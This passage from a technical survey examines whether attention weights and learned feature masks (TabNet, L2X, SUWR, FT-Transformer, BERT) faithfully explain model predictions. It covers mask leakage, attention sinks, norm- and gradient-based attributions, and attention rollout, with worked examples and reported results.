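$$p(y \mid x_{\text{in}}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{in}}, h)$$

Here x_in is the values of the selected features and *h* is the mask. The perfect selector in the switch example violates this condition. If we know only that x₁ is +1, the output is +1 with probability 3/4. If we also know that the selector chose x₁, the switch must be 1, and the probability rises to 1. The selector also has feature leakage, which means that the mask gives extra information about the values of hidden features, because its mask reveals the switch. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage only if the probability of each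 selection depends solely on the values of the selected features.

Their method, SUWR, meets this requirement by uncovering features step by step. It bases each choice only on the features it has already uncovered and never covers one again. In the switch example, it could uncover the switch first and then x₁ or x₂, so its selection would include the reason for the choice. However, SUWR has to make its first choice before seeing any features, with the same probabilities for every input, and the selector may have to run many times for one prediction. SUWR guarantees that the prediction used only the selected features, but it does not measure how much each one contributed or in which direction.

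The same objection applies to attention networks, although the masks of L2X, INVASE and SUWR are not attention weights. An attention network also computes its weights from features that may receive no weight, and it trains the part that computes the weights together with the part that makes the prediction.

### How TabNet selects features

Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, built instance-wise selection into a single network for tables. TabNet works through a series of decision steps, usually between three and ten. At each step it computes a mask with one value per column, multiplies the columns by these values, and sends the result through a block of layers called a feature transformer. One part of the block's output, *d*, contributes to the prediction, and the other, *a*, helps to determine the next mask:

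$$M[i] = \text{sparsemax}\bigl(P[i-1]\cdot h_i(a[i-1])\bigr), \qquad \bigl[d[i],\, a[i]\bigr] = f_i\bigl(M[i]\cdot f\bigr)$$

In these formulas *f* is the row of features, h_i is a small learned layer and f_i is the feature transformer. The mask values are non-negative and add up to 1, as attention weights do, and sparsemax makes many of them exactly zero. But TabNet keeps the masked columns as separate numbers instead of adding them up to form a weighted average, and the feature transformer can combine them in complicated ways.

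The factor P, called the prior scale, keeps track of how much the network has already used each column:

$$P[i] = \prod_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(\gamma - M[j]\bigr)$$

The multiplier starts at 1 for every column. If γ is 1.5 and a column has a value of 1 in the first mask, the network multiplies that column's next score by 0.5 and an unused column's by 1.5. If γ is 1, the used column's multiplier is 0, which Arık and Pfister intend to confine each column to one step. A low value in a later mask may therefore mean that the network has already used the column, not that the column is irrelevant. During training, a further penalty on the masks' entropy favours masks that concentrate on a few columns.

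To make a prediction, TabNet sets the negative entries of each *d* to zero, adds up the results from all steps, and applies a final linear layer. For a single importance score per column, Arık and Pfister combine the masks, weighting each step by the sum of its positive entries, η:

$$M_{\text{agg},j} = \frac{\sum_i \eta[i]\,M_j[i]}{\sum_j\sum_i \eta[i]\,M_j[i]}$$

If two steps have η values of 3 and 1, and a column's mask values at those steps are 0.5 and 0.1, the column's score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1)/(3 + 1) = 0.4.

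Arık and Pfister note that a mask value would correspond to a column's importance if the feature transformer were linear, but it isn't. In their illustration, it has four layers, each with a nonlinear gate. Even with a linear transformer, the mask value alone wouldn't seem to measure importance, because a column's effect would be its mask value times its own value times a learned coefficient, which could be zero. The step weight η has a similar weakness, because it measures how large a step's entries are before the final layer, which may multiply them by small coefficients or let them cancel out. Since neither η nor the masks can be negative, the aggregate score can't show whether a column raised or lowered the output.

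They also write that a column with a mask value of 0 should make no contribution to the decision, but a column can have a value of 0 in every mask and still influence which features are selected, as the switch does. Before the first step there is no mask, so if the first mask differs between samples, the network must have computed it from unmasked features. *InterpreTabNet* (Si, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (Wa, Lu and Wang, 2023), which present later variants of TabNet, both explicitly define the first mask as a function of all the input features.

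Oosterhuis and colleagues found direct evidence that TabNet's masks leak. They built a task with ten binary features and a label equal to (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)². TabNet predicted this label perfectly while selecting only two features. No two features determine the label, so the missing information must have come from the choice of features. L2X and INVASE also did better than is possible without leakage. So did REAL-X, although Jethani and colleagues had designed it to prevent leakage by training its predictor on random selections.

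### What the synthetic tests show

Arık and Pfister tested TabNet on six artificial datasets in which the relevant columns are known. Each has eleven columns of random numbers and 10,000 training samples. In three of the datasets, column 11 determines which other columns affect the label. In Syn4, the label depends on columns 1 and 2 if column 11 is negative, and on columns 3 to 6 otherwise. Syn5 and Syn6 use other pairs of column groups. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance).

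| Method | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| L2X | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| Global selection | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| INVASE | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.877 |
| TabNet | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing columns that are irrelevant for every sample. On Syn4, global selection raises the AUC by 0.216, and TabNet adds another 0.002, much less than the standard deviation of 0.017 across its runs. On Syn6, TabNet adds 0.020, a clearer gain. AUC measures prediction, so a model can have a high AUC even if its masks leave out the switch.

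The published pictures of the masks are more relevant to explanation than the AUCs. On Syn4, TabNet devotes a mask to column 11 and gives almost no weight to the irrelevant columns. But the pictures come from different models than the AUCs. According to a footnote, the pictured models were trained on 10 million samples instead of 10,000 because the larger datasets produced sharper masks.

Oosterhuis and colleagues later checked the selections of models trained on 10,000 samples. Their results for Syn4 were:

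| Method | How often it selected the switch | Share of relevant columns selected | Share of selected columns that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% |

TabNet almost always selected the switch, a much better result than its ability to leak would suggest. One likely reason is that its penalty favours concentrated masks but doesn't depend on how many columns are used over all steps, so a step that uses only the switch satisfies it completely. However, nearly three in ten of the columns TabNet selected were irrelevant to that sample's label, so the masks alone would often mislead a user about which columns were relevant. INVASE selected few irrelevant columns but omitted the switch almost half the time. In Jethani and colleagues' earlier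 test on a dataset of the same design, INVASE omitted the switch in 59% of cases and L2X omitted it in 76%.

### Comparisons on real data

Nobody knows the correct importance scores for real data, so Arık and Pfister compared TabNet's scores with those of other methods. Their main example is the Adult Census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. They call TabNet's ranking of the twelve features consistent with those from well-known methods. The rankings in their table give a rank correlation of about 0.64 between TabNet and SHAP (1 would be identical order, 0 no relationship). Both put age first, but marital status is second for SHAP and ninth for TabNet, while capital loss is ninth for SHAP and fourth for TabNet. The correlation between the SHAP ranking and the built-in ranking of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, is lower, at about 0.48.

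Neither the agreement nor the disagreement shows much. Arık and Pfister attribute the established rankings to a paper on SHAP for tree ensembles and a public notebook, so the SHAP ranks almost certainly belong to a different model. Two models can rely on different features and predict equally well, especially when features overlap, as marital status does with "relationship", which records whether someone is a husband or wife. A fair test would apply SHAP to the same trained TabNet. Even then, the rankings would be global and wouldn't show whether the mask for one person explains that person's prediction.

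The mushroom example has the same weakness. TabNet predicts with 100% accuracy whether a mushroom is edible and assigns 43% of the importance to odour. Arık and Pfister contrast this with shares below 30% from LIME and two attribution methods for neural networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. The lower figures come from another paper and probably another model. Arık and Pfister consider the higher share more appropriate because odour alone is enough for over 98.5% accuracy. However, that accuracy is a property of the data, and a model could match it using other columns that carry the same information. A faithful score for that model would give odour a small share.

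### Later tests of learned masks

If mask scores show which features matter in a dataset, they should be similar each time someone trains the network. Wa and colleagues tested this on records of credit card clients in Taiwan, using networks trained to predict who would miss a payment. For each of three training-set sizes, they trained nine networks, added up each network's masks to get one score per feature, and correlated the scores for every pair of networks. With 5,000 clients, a third of TabNet's correlations were below 0.3. With 10,000 clients, only 7% were that low, but about three quarters were still below 0.7 and none reached 0.9. These correlations are too low to treat the ranking from a single network as a finding about the clients. The masks may still describe each network correctly, because the networks may have learned to use different features.

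Si and colleagues criticise TabNet's masks as hard to read. On the Adult Census data, many features received some weight in every mask, and even a TabNet with only two steps used every feature in at least one of its two masks. They propose a variant called InterpreTabNet (Wa and colleagues gave the same name to a different variant). It draws each mask from a probability distribution that concentrates on one feature, and it is trained to make the masks differ between steps. It was more accurate than TabNet on four of seven datasets, including Adult Census (87.4% against 85.6%), and less accurate on the other three, including mushrooms (96.6% against 99.9%).

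As evidence of better interpretability, Si and colleagues asked 20 master's and doctoral students which of five figures was best for determining the important features. Thirteen chose InterpreTabNet's masks and three chose TabNet's, which is evidence of plausibility. Their evidence for faithfulness comes from the six synthetic datasets, where InterpreTabNet did better than earlier methods on four and highlighted the columns that generate the labels. This is stronger evidence than the students' choices, but it shows only that the masks match the process that generated the labels, and the network may have computed its output in another way. Sparser masks don't remove leakage either, because the first mask still depends on all the features.

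Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, make the stronger claim that attention weights measure feature importance better than SHAP. Their network, sTabNet, places an attention layer over the columns of a table. On generated datasets with 10 informative columns and 90 columns of noise, its attention weights separated the two groups more clearly than SHAP values did. However, they calculated the SHAP values for XGBoost, whose accuracy fell more steeply as the task became harder. SHAP values should reflect a model's failure to find the informative columns, so the experiment compares two models as much as two methods of explanation. The researchers also removed the columns with the highest average attention and retrained, after which accuracy dropped sharply. This indicates that those columns were useful across the dataset, but it doesn't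 show whether the weights explain any single prediction.

### Attention averaged over samples

Averaging over many samples turns attention weights into a global measure, as it does SHAP values. Gorishniy and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, did this for FT-Transformer, a transformer that treats each column of a table as a token. The network adds one extra position that collects information for the prediction. They took the weights that each feature receives when the network updates this position and averaged them over all samples, layers and heads:

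$$p_j = \frac{1}{N L H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_j^{(i,l,h)}$$

Here α_j is the weight on feature *j* for sample *i* in layer *l* and head *h*.

They used permutation importance as the standard and measured how well two other rankings correlated with it. One ranking came from the averaged attention weights and the other from Integrated Gradients, which scores each feature by how sensitive the output is to it along a path from a baseline to the input. Attention did about as well as Integrated Gradients. Because attention needs far fewer runs than permutation importance, they recommend it as a way to save computation.

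The comparison is careful, since all three rankings describe the same model, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Gorishniy and colleagues note that similar performance doesn't mean attention and Integrated Gradients give similar rankings. Two rankings that each correlate at 0.8 with a third may correlate with each other at only 0.28. Rankings can also agree well on average but explain individual predictions poorly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

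Averaging also can't restore information that the individual weights lack. In the switch example, the perfect selector's average weights are 0.5 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 0 for the switch, while all three inputs have a permutation importance of 1. The average absolute Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so they also rank the switch last but still give it some importance.

More recent work on tabular transformers has used attention to study relationships between columns and the role of individual heads. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) measures the strength of the connection between two columns by the average weight that one receives when FT-Transformer updates the other. The softmax normalisation distorts comparisons between rows, so the paper first reverses it. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026)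 develops a score for how much each head contributes to learning a dataset. This score could help someone choose which of a model's heatmaps to examine, but a head that is important for the dataset may still put most of its weight on a feature that had little effect on a particular prediction.

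## The difference between a position's weight and its effect on the output

A position can have a large attention weight but little effect on the output because its contribution is the weight multiplied by the content at that position. In "slick but hollow", the words have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 but contribute +0.4, 0 and −0.6 to the score. A heatmap of the weights doesn't show that "but" adds nothing, that "slick" raises the score, or that "hollow" lowers it.

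The film review model uses single numbers as content, but the same arithmetic holds inside a transformer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here x_j is the hidden state at position *j*. The matrix W^V and the constant b^V turn it into a value vector, which W^O then turns into f(x_j). Position *j* adds α_ij f(x_j) to the hidden state at position *i*, but a heatmap shows only α_ij.

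Chedid (2026) shows in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that moving an amount δ of weight from position 2 to position 1, with everything else unchanged, changes the sum by δ(v₁ − v₂). In the film review, moving 0.1 from "but" to "hollow" lowers the output by 0.2, while moving the same amount from "hollow" to "slick" raises it by 0.6. Moving weight between two positions with equal content changes nothing. A reader can't tell from the weights alone which of these cases applies.

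The products of weight and content add up exactly to the sum, but only for the weights that the network computed for this input. Each product includes the effect a word has through its own content, but not the effect it has by changing the other words' weights. This is why "but" has a product of 0 and a leave-one-out effect of +0.3.

### What gradient and LIME explanations add

Lopardo and colleagues separated these two effects mathematically for a small text classifier. Their model has one attention layer with K heads. Each head computes a single query, at a special token added for classification, and uses it to form a weighted sum of the value vectors v_t. A final linear layer W_ℓ turns each head's sum into a number, and the model outputs the average of these numbers. The number W_ℓ v_t corresponds to the content score in the film example.

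They first derived the gradient, which says how fast the output changes when one slightly changes a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. For a single head, their Theorem 4.1 gives

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_{att}}}\, W_\ell\Bigl(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Bigr) W_k^\top q$$

and with several heads one averages this expression over them. The term before the plus sign is the effect of changing the token's content while its weight stays fixed. The term after it is the effect of changing the token's key, and with it the weights. Its size depends on how far the token's value vector differs from the weighted average of all value vectors. If a token's content equals the average, giving it more weight makes no difference.

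The film review illustrates this second effect. If one word's score before the softmax rises slightly, the output changes at the rate α_t(c_t − output), where c_t is the word's content score. This rate is 0.1 × (4 + 0.2) = +0.42 for "slick", 0.6 × (0 + 0.2) = +0.12 for "but", and 0.3 × (−2 + 0.2) = −0.54 for "hollow". The rates have the same signs as the leave-one-out effects, and both measures rank the words in the same order by absolute value.

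Both terms of the theorem contain α_t as a factor, which helps explain why attention weights sometimes correlate with gradient-based scores. But the attention weight leaves out the factors that multiply it: the value matrix, the final layer, the query and key matrix, and the comparison with the average. Some of these can be negative, so a token with a positive weight can have a negative gradient score.

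Theorem 5.1 does the same for LIME, but as an approximation. With a single head, the LIME coefficient of the word at position *t* is roughly

$$\beta \approx \frac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\bigl(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\bigr)$$

where the subscript *h* marks the weight and value vector of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. The expression in brackets compares what the word contributes with what the placeholder would contribute. Suppose that, in a long review, one word has a weight of 0.02 and a content score of +4, another has a weight of 0.06 and a content score of 0, and the placeholder has a weight of 0.01 and a content score of +1. After multiplication by W_ℓ, the bracket is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07 for the first word and 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 for the other. The word with three times the weight gets a score one seventh as large, with the opposite sign.

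Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient methods and LIME can give more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their argument is convincing for the value vectors and the final layer, because the model uses both to produce its output. But the placeholder comes from LIME, not from the model, so where LIME and attention differ because of it, the difference isn't evidence against attention.

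The theorems apply to a much simpler network than a modern language model. The simpler network has no further layers, no nonlinear steps after attention, and no skip connections, which in a transformer carry each hidden state past the attention step unchanged. The LIME result also assumes many altered copies, a wide kernel, and a long document in which no word occurs twice. It still matched LIME's scores well on a review of 99 tokens with 71 distinct words, but the researchers expect it to fail when many tokens are identical.

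The model also uses the same query for every review, because the query comes from a fixed token before any other token has influenced it. This simplification matters more for explanation. A word can take weight away from other words, but it can't do what the switch did in the earlier example and change which of them score highly. The model therefore leaves out one of the main ways a feature with little weight can determine a prediction.

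### The length of what a position contributes

Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted vector αf(x) instead of the weight α. A position with a large weight but a very short vector f(x) then gets a low score. To combine the heads of one layer, they add the heads' vectors before measuring the length, so that contributions in opposite directions cancel out.

They tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages using BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph, although changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. Clark's group suspected that a head puts weight on the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. The norms support this explanation, because separators with larger weights tended to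 have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token at the start, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

For ordinary words, the weight is nearly unrelated to the length of the vector. The lengths varied only modestly within an average head, with a standard deviation of 22% of their mean. The weights of ordinary words may so still be a rough guide to how much each one contributes within a head, but the weights of separators and punctuation are badly misleading.

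BERT reduces the influence of frequent words like "the" mainly by giving them short vectors rather than small attention weights, so a heatmap of the weights doesn't show this effect. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, with rarer words having longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06.

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues tested attention heatmaps in their original use, matching words in a translation. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and matched each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the weighted vector with the largest norm. Measured against a human reference, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with norms, compared with 28.4 and 21.0 for two established alignment programs. The weight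 and norm results came from matching German words with the English word that the network had just received as input. When the German words were matched with the English word that the network was about to produce, the error rates rose to 47.7 and 41.4. Assigning a row of the heatmap to the wrong word therefore raised the error rate more than using weights instead of norms did.

The formula gives a good reason to think that the norms are more faithful, but better agreement with human alignments doesn't prove it. Norms are also limited because a length is never negative. For "slick but hollow", the norms are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The zero correctly shows that "but" adds nothing, but the other two norms don't show that "slick" and "hollow" push the score in opposite directions. A vector with a large norm may also point in a direction that makes no difference to the later layers.

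### When the highest-weighted feature counts against the prediction

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how often the missing sign leads to wrong explanations. They used nine explanation methods and eight model architectures on tasks that included sentiment analysis and questions about images. For each prediction, they removed the feature with the largest score in absolute value and measured how the model's confidence in its original answer changed. Removing a feature with a positive score should lower confidence, so they counted a violation if confidence rose. They averaged the results over three ways of removing features so that the outcome would not depend on any one of them.

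Attention fails this test on the film review. The prediction is negative, and "but" has the largest weight, yet removing it makes the output even more negative. A heatmap of the weights would show "but" as the main reason for a prediction that it weakened.

Liu and colleagues compared the raw weights with a method that multiplies each weight by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that weight alone increases. In the small film review model, this gradient is the word's content score, so the method gives the products +0.4, 0 and −0.6. They also tested versions that kept only the size or only the sign of the gradient. The table shows the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

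| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

On these datasets, the feature with the largest attention weight worked against the prediction in roughly three to four cases out of ten. The weights are not useless, but a user who sees one heatmap can't tell whether its top feature worked against the prediction. The raw weights and the norm-based scores of Kobayashi and colleagues were among the worst methods on this test.

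Liu and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the missing sign, but the table suggests that this is only part of the reason. Scores based on the size of the gradient are never negative either, yet they reduce the violations by between about a third and three quarters, which is possible only if they rank a different feature first. Raw attention therefore seems to have both problems that the film review illustrates, since it often ranks the wrong feature first and can't show the direction of a feature's effect.

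Violations became more frequent with nearly every method as the researchers added nonlinear layers to the models. Common measures of faithfulness didn't detect the problem, because they remove many features at once and average over them. In two image-question models, attention failed the test in about 40% of cases and still scored well on some of those measures. However, the test covers only the top feature, and removing a feature can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, which may change the model's confidence for unrelated reasons.

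### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, a position that receives large weight while contributing little content. In today's language models, the sink is usually the first position, which often holds a special token marking the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, almost 80% of all attention went to this token. In a separate measurement, about 80% of the model's heads gave the first position an average weight of at least 0.3. An averaged heatmap of such a model therefore mostly shows a token that carries no information about the input.

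*One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a large weight can have little effect because the length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths. Suppose ordinary value vectors have a length of 1 and the attention sink's has a length of 0.1. If the sink receives a weight of 0.8, it contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the other positions together contribute at most 0.2. The head then adds little to the hidden state, which is almost the same as switching it off. A length of 0.1 is realistic for the sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared five open-weight models and found that the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head.

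One attention head in Google's Gemma 7B uses the difference between weight and effect. Barbero and colleagues describe it as working like an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight there, and otherwise it puts the weight on the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

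In this sense, "but" is the sink of the film review, since it only weakens the other words. Barbero and colleagues observed a similar effect in Gemma 7B when they replaced a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best". The change had a limited effect on the hidden states at other positions when the initial token was in place, but it spread much further when they removed that token. A sink can therefore have a large effect on the output even though its content matters little.

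Researchers disagree about why sinks develop. The earlier study *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are short but lie at a small angle to the queries of other tokens, which is enough to give the token a large weight. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Each layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the hidden states could become too similar to distinguish. Weight on a sink reduces this blending. They predicted from this that sinks would be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they report evidence for both.

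*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested possible causes of attention sinks by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changing one part of the design at a time. In the standard model, 46.0% of heads had a sink. Adding a gate, a learned multiplier that scales each part of a head's output depending on the current hidden state, reduced the share to 4.5%, and the model predicted text as well as the standard one. With a gate whose settings were fixed, the share was 42.2%. This suggests that sinks reduce a head's output when it isn't useful, and that they are unnecessary when the network has another way to do this.

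Raising the maximum length of the training texts from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed the share of sink heads only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text, the share fell to between 1.2% and 13.0%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words when distant ones aren't useful. Their account differs from the over-mixing account on whether long texts cause sinks, but in both, a sink limits how much information a head takes in.

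Sun and colleagues also traced how a position becomes a sink. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, an early layer gives the first token a few extremely large values. A later normalisation step shrinks all its other values, so its hidden state is almost the same whatever the token was. Its key is then nearly constant too, and in a sink head the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match ordinary tokens' keys. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced such extreme values when placed first, but rarely in later positions. A first word may therefore have a large weight only because it comes first. The extreme values aren't essential to sinks, however, since 44.7% of heads still had a sink after a different normalisation removed most of these values.

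Some attention sinks do affect the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with short value vectors from those with long ones, which can dominate a head's output at many positions. Even a short vector can matter. According to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a sink adds nearly the same vector to the output at every position, and turning the heads' outputs towards that vector improved performance. *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews the proposed explanations for sinks, cites work arguing that they encode global information that affects the generated text. A sink's attention weight is large whether or not the sink matters, so one has to examine its value vector to find out.

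### Where a head reads and what it writes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes each attention head as two largely separate computations. One combines the query and key matrices to compute α_ij, which determines the positions from which the head takes information. The other combines the value and output matrices to compute f(x_j), which is what the head adds to the hidden state if it takes information from position j. Either can change while the other stays the same. For example, retraining the film model could change the content score of "but" from 0 to −5 without altering any attention weight.

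Attention weights are therefore a limited but accurate record of routing. In the film model, 60% of the weight in the sum fell on "but", and no post-hoc method is needed to estimate this number. A weight of exactly zero also shows that the head took no content directly from that position in that step. Critics of attention as explanation can accept these claims because they follow from the formula. But the weights describe one step in one head, and the hidden state at a position may already contain information from other words.

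Attention weights also don't show why a head routes information from one position rather than another. Elhage and colleagues found an example in small networks with two attention layers. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again. At the second "Aunt", a head they call an induction head takes information from "Sally", which helps the network predict "Sally" as the next word. The head can find this position because a head in the earlier layer has already recorded in the hidden state at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". The induction head's weights show that it attends to "Sally", but not that it does so because the word before "Sally" matches the current word.

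Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic faced the same problem in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They broke down a language model's hidden states into components that people can interpret, such as one that represents a particular place or topic, and traced how these components influenced one another on a single prompt. To make this manageable, they held all attention weights at the values the model had computed for that prompt. With fixed weights, an attention head only multiplies and adds, so they could divide its output exactly among the components that contributed to it. The method therefore explained what information a head passed on, but not why it took that information from one position rather than another. They acknowledged that this sometimes left out the most interesting part of a computation.

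A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the weights themselves in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Since the score between two positions is a dot product, it becomes a sum over pairs of components if each hidden state is a sum of components. Leaving aside constants and information about position, it is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b \left(x_i^{(a)} W_Q\right)\cdot\left(x_j^{(b)} W_K\right)$$

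where *a* runs over the components at the position that receives the information and *b* over those at the position that supplies it. The largest terms show which combination of components produced the score. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the researchers could trace the attention on the right option to a component that marked it as the correct answer.

This method explains the score before the softmax, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. In the film review, deleting "hollow" raises the weight of "but" from 0.6 to 0.86, although the score of "but" hasn't changed. Explaining why a position received a large weight therefore also requires explaining why the other positions didn't score higher.

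## How information from different inputs mixes before it is weighted

In a network with several layers, only the first layer's attention weights apply to individual words. In a later layer, the weight on position 5 applies to the hidden state at that position, which already contains information from other words. A heatmap that prints this weight over word 5 therefore shows the weight of the whole hidden state as if it belonged to that word alone.

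Recurrent networks mix information from different words before they compute any attention weights. The hidden state at the fifth word depends on the state at the fourth, which depends on the state at the third, so it can contain information from all five words. Many models also process the text from right to left and join the two states, so the joined state at the fifth word can contain information from the whole text. This mixing happens through learned matrices, so the attention weights don't show it. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so at least part of the mixing can be traced through the attention weights of earlier layers.

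### A two-word example

Suppose a transformer with one attention layer reads two words. In that layer, position 1 takes all its content from word 1, while position 2 takes 0.8 of its content from word 1 and 0.2 from word 2. A final attention step, the readout, then combines the two positions into one vector for the prediction, with a weight of 0.1 on position 1 and 0.9 on position 2.

A heatmap of the readout's weights shows 0.9 for word 2, although four fifths of the content at position 2 came from word 1. One can correct for this by multiplying the weights along each route from a word to the readout, then adding the products for that word. Word 1 then gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and word 2 gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

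This calculation leaves out the skip connection, which adds each hidden state to the result of the attention step. If half of each first-layer state comes through the skip connection, position 2 gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from word 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 from word 2. The totals become 0.46 for word 1 and 0.54 for word 2, so word 2 again has the larger share. If a share *m* of each state comes through attention, word 1's total is 0.1 + 0.72*m*, which is larger than word 2's only if *m* is above about 0.56. *m* can't be calculated from the attention weights.

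### How much mixing there is in BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the mixing instead of assuming it. They split the result of each attention step, including the skip connection and the normalisation that follows, into one vector per source position. They then compared the length of what came from other positions with the length of what came from the position itself:

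$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{from position } i \rVert}$$

In BERT, this ratio averaged 18.8% per layer. It would be 97.1% if calculated from attention weights alone, and 48.6% if the skip connection were counted as half. The ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers, so no fixed share is right for all of them. If position 2 in the two-word example took 18.8% of its content from word 1, the result would change again.

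| How the first layer is counted | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (readout weights only) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Attention weights only | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Half attention, half skip connection | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 18.8% from the other position | 0.27 | 0.73 |

A small amount of mixing per layer can add up over twelve layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) estimated the total mixing in BERT by measuring how sensitive each hidden state is to a small change in each input token. The sensitivities for each hidden state were expressed as shares that add up to 1. A token's median share in the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

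The 30.6% after one layer seems to contradict the finding that about 81% comes from the position itself, but part of the difference probably comes from how the two figures are calculated. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from other positions before measuring the length of the sum, so these vectors can cancel out. Brunner and colleagues measure every token's effect separately and then add up the sizes. They also include the feed-forward part of each layer, which Kobayashi and colleagues left out. This part further transforms the hidden state at each position.

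A hidden state still usually identifies the word at its position. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear function to recover each input token from the hidden state at its position, choosing among the tokens of the same sentence, and it was right for 93% of tokens in the last layer. But the hidden state also contains information from other words, and an attention weight on it applies to that information too.

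### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which applies the calculation from the two-word example to all layers. They first average the attention weights over the heads of each layer, which gives a matrix W with one row per receiving position. A skip connection turns the hidden states V into V + WV = (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Dividing by 2 makes each row add up to 1 again:

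$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

For a classifier, the row of the position used for the prediction contains one score per input token.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They ranked the tokens by their scores and compared the ranking with those obtained by replacing each token with a placeholder and by using gradients. They also compared the scores with gradients for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on sentiment analysis. The table gives average rank correlations for the last layer, including those for attention flow, their second method.

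| Task and comparison | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, replacing tokens | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

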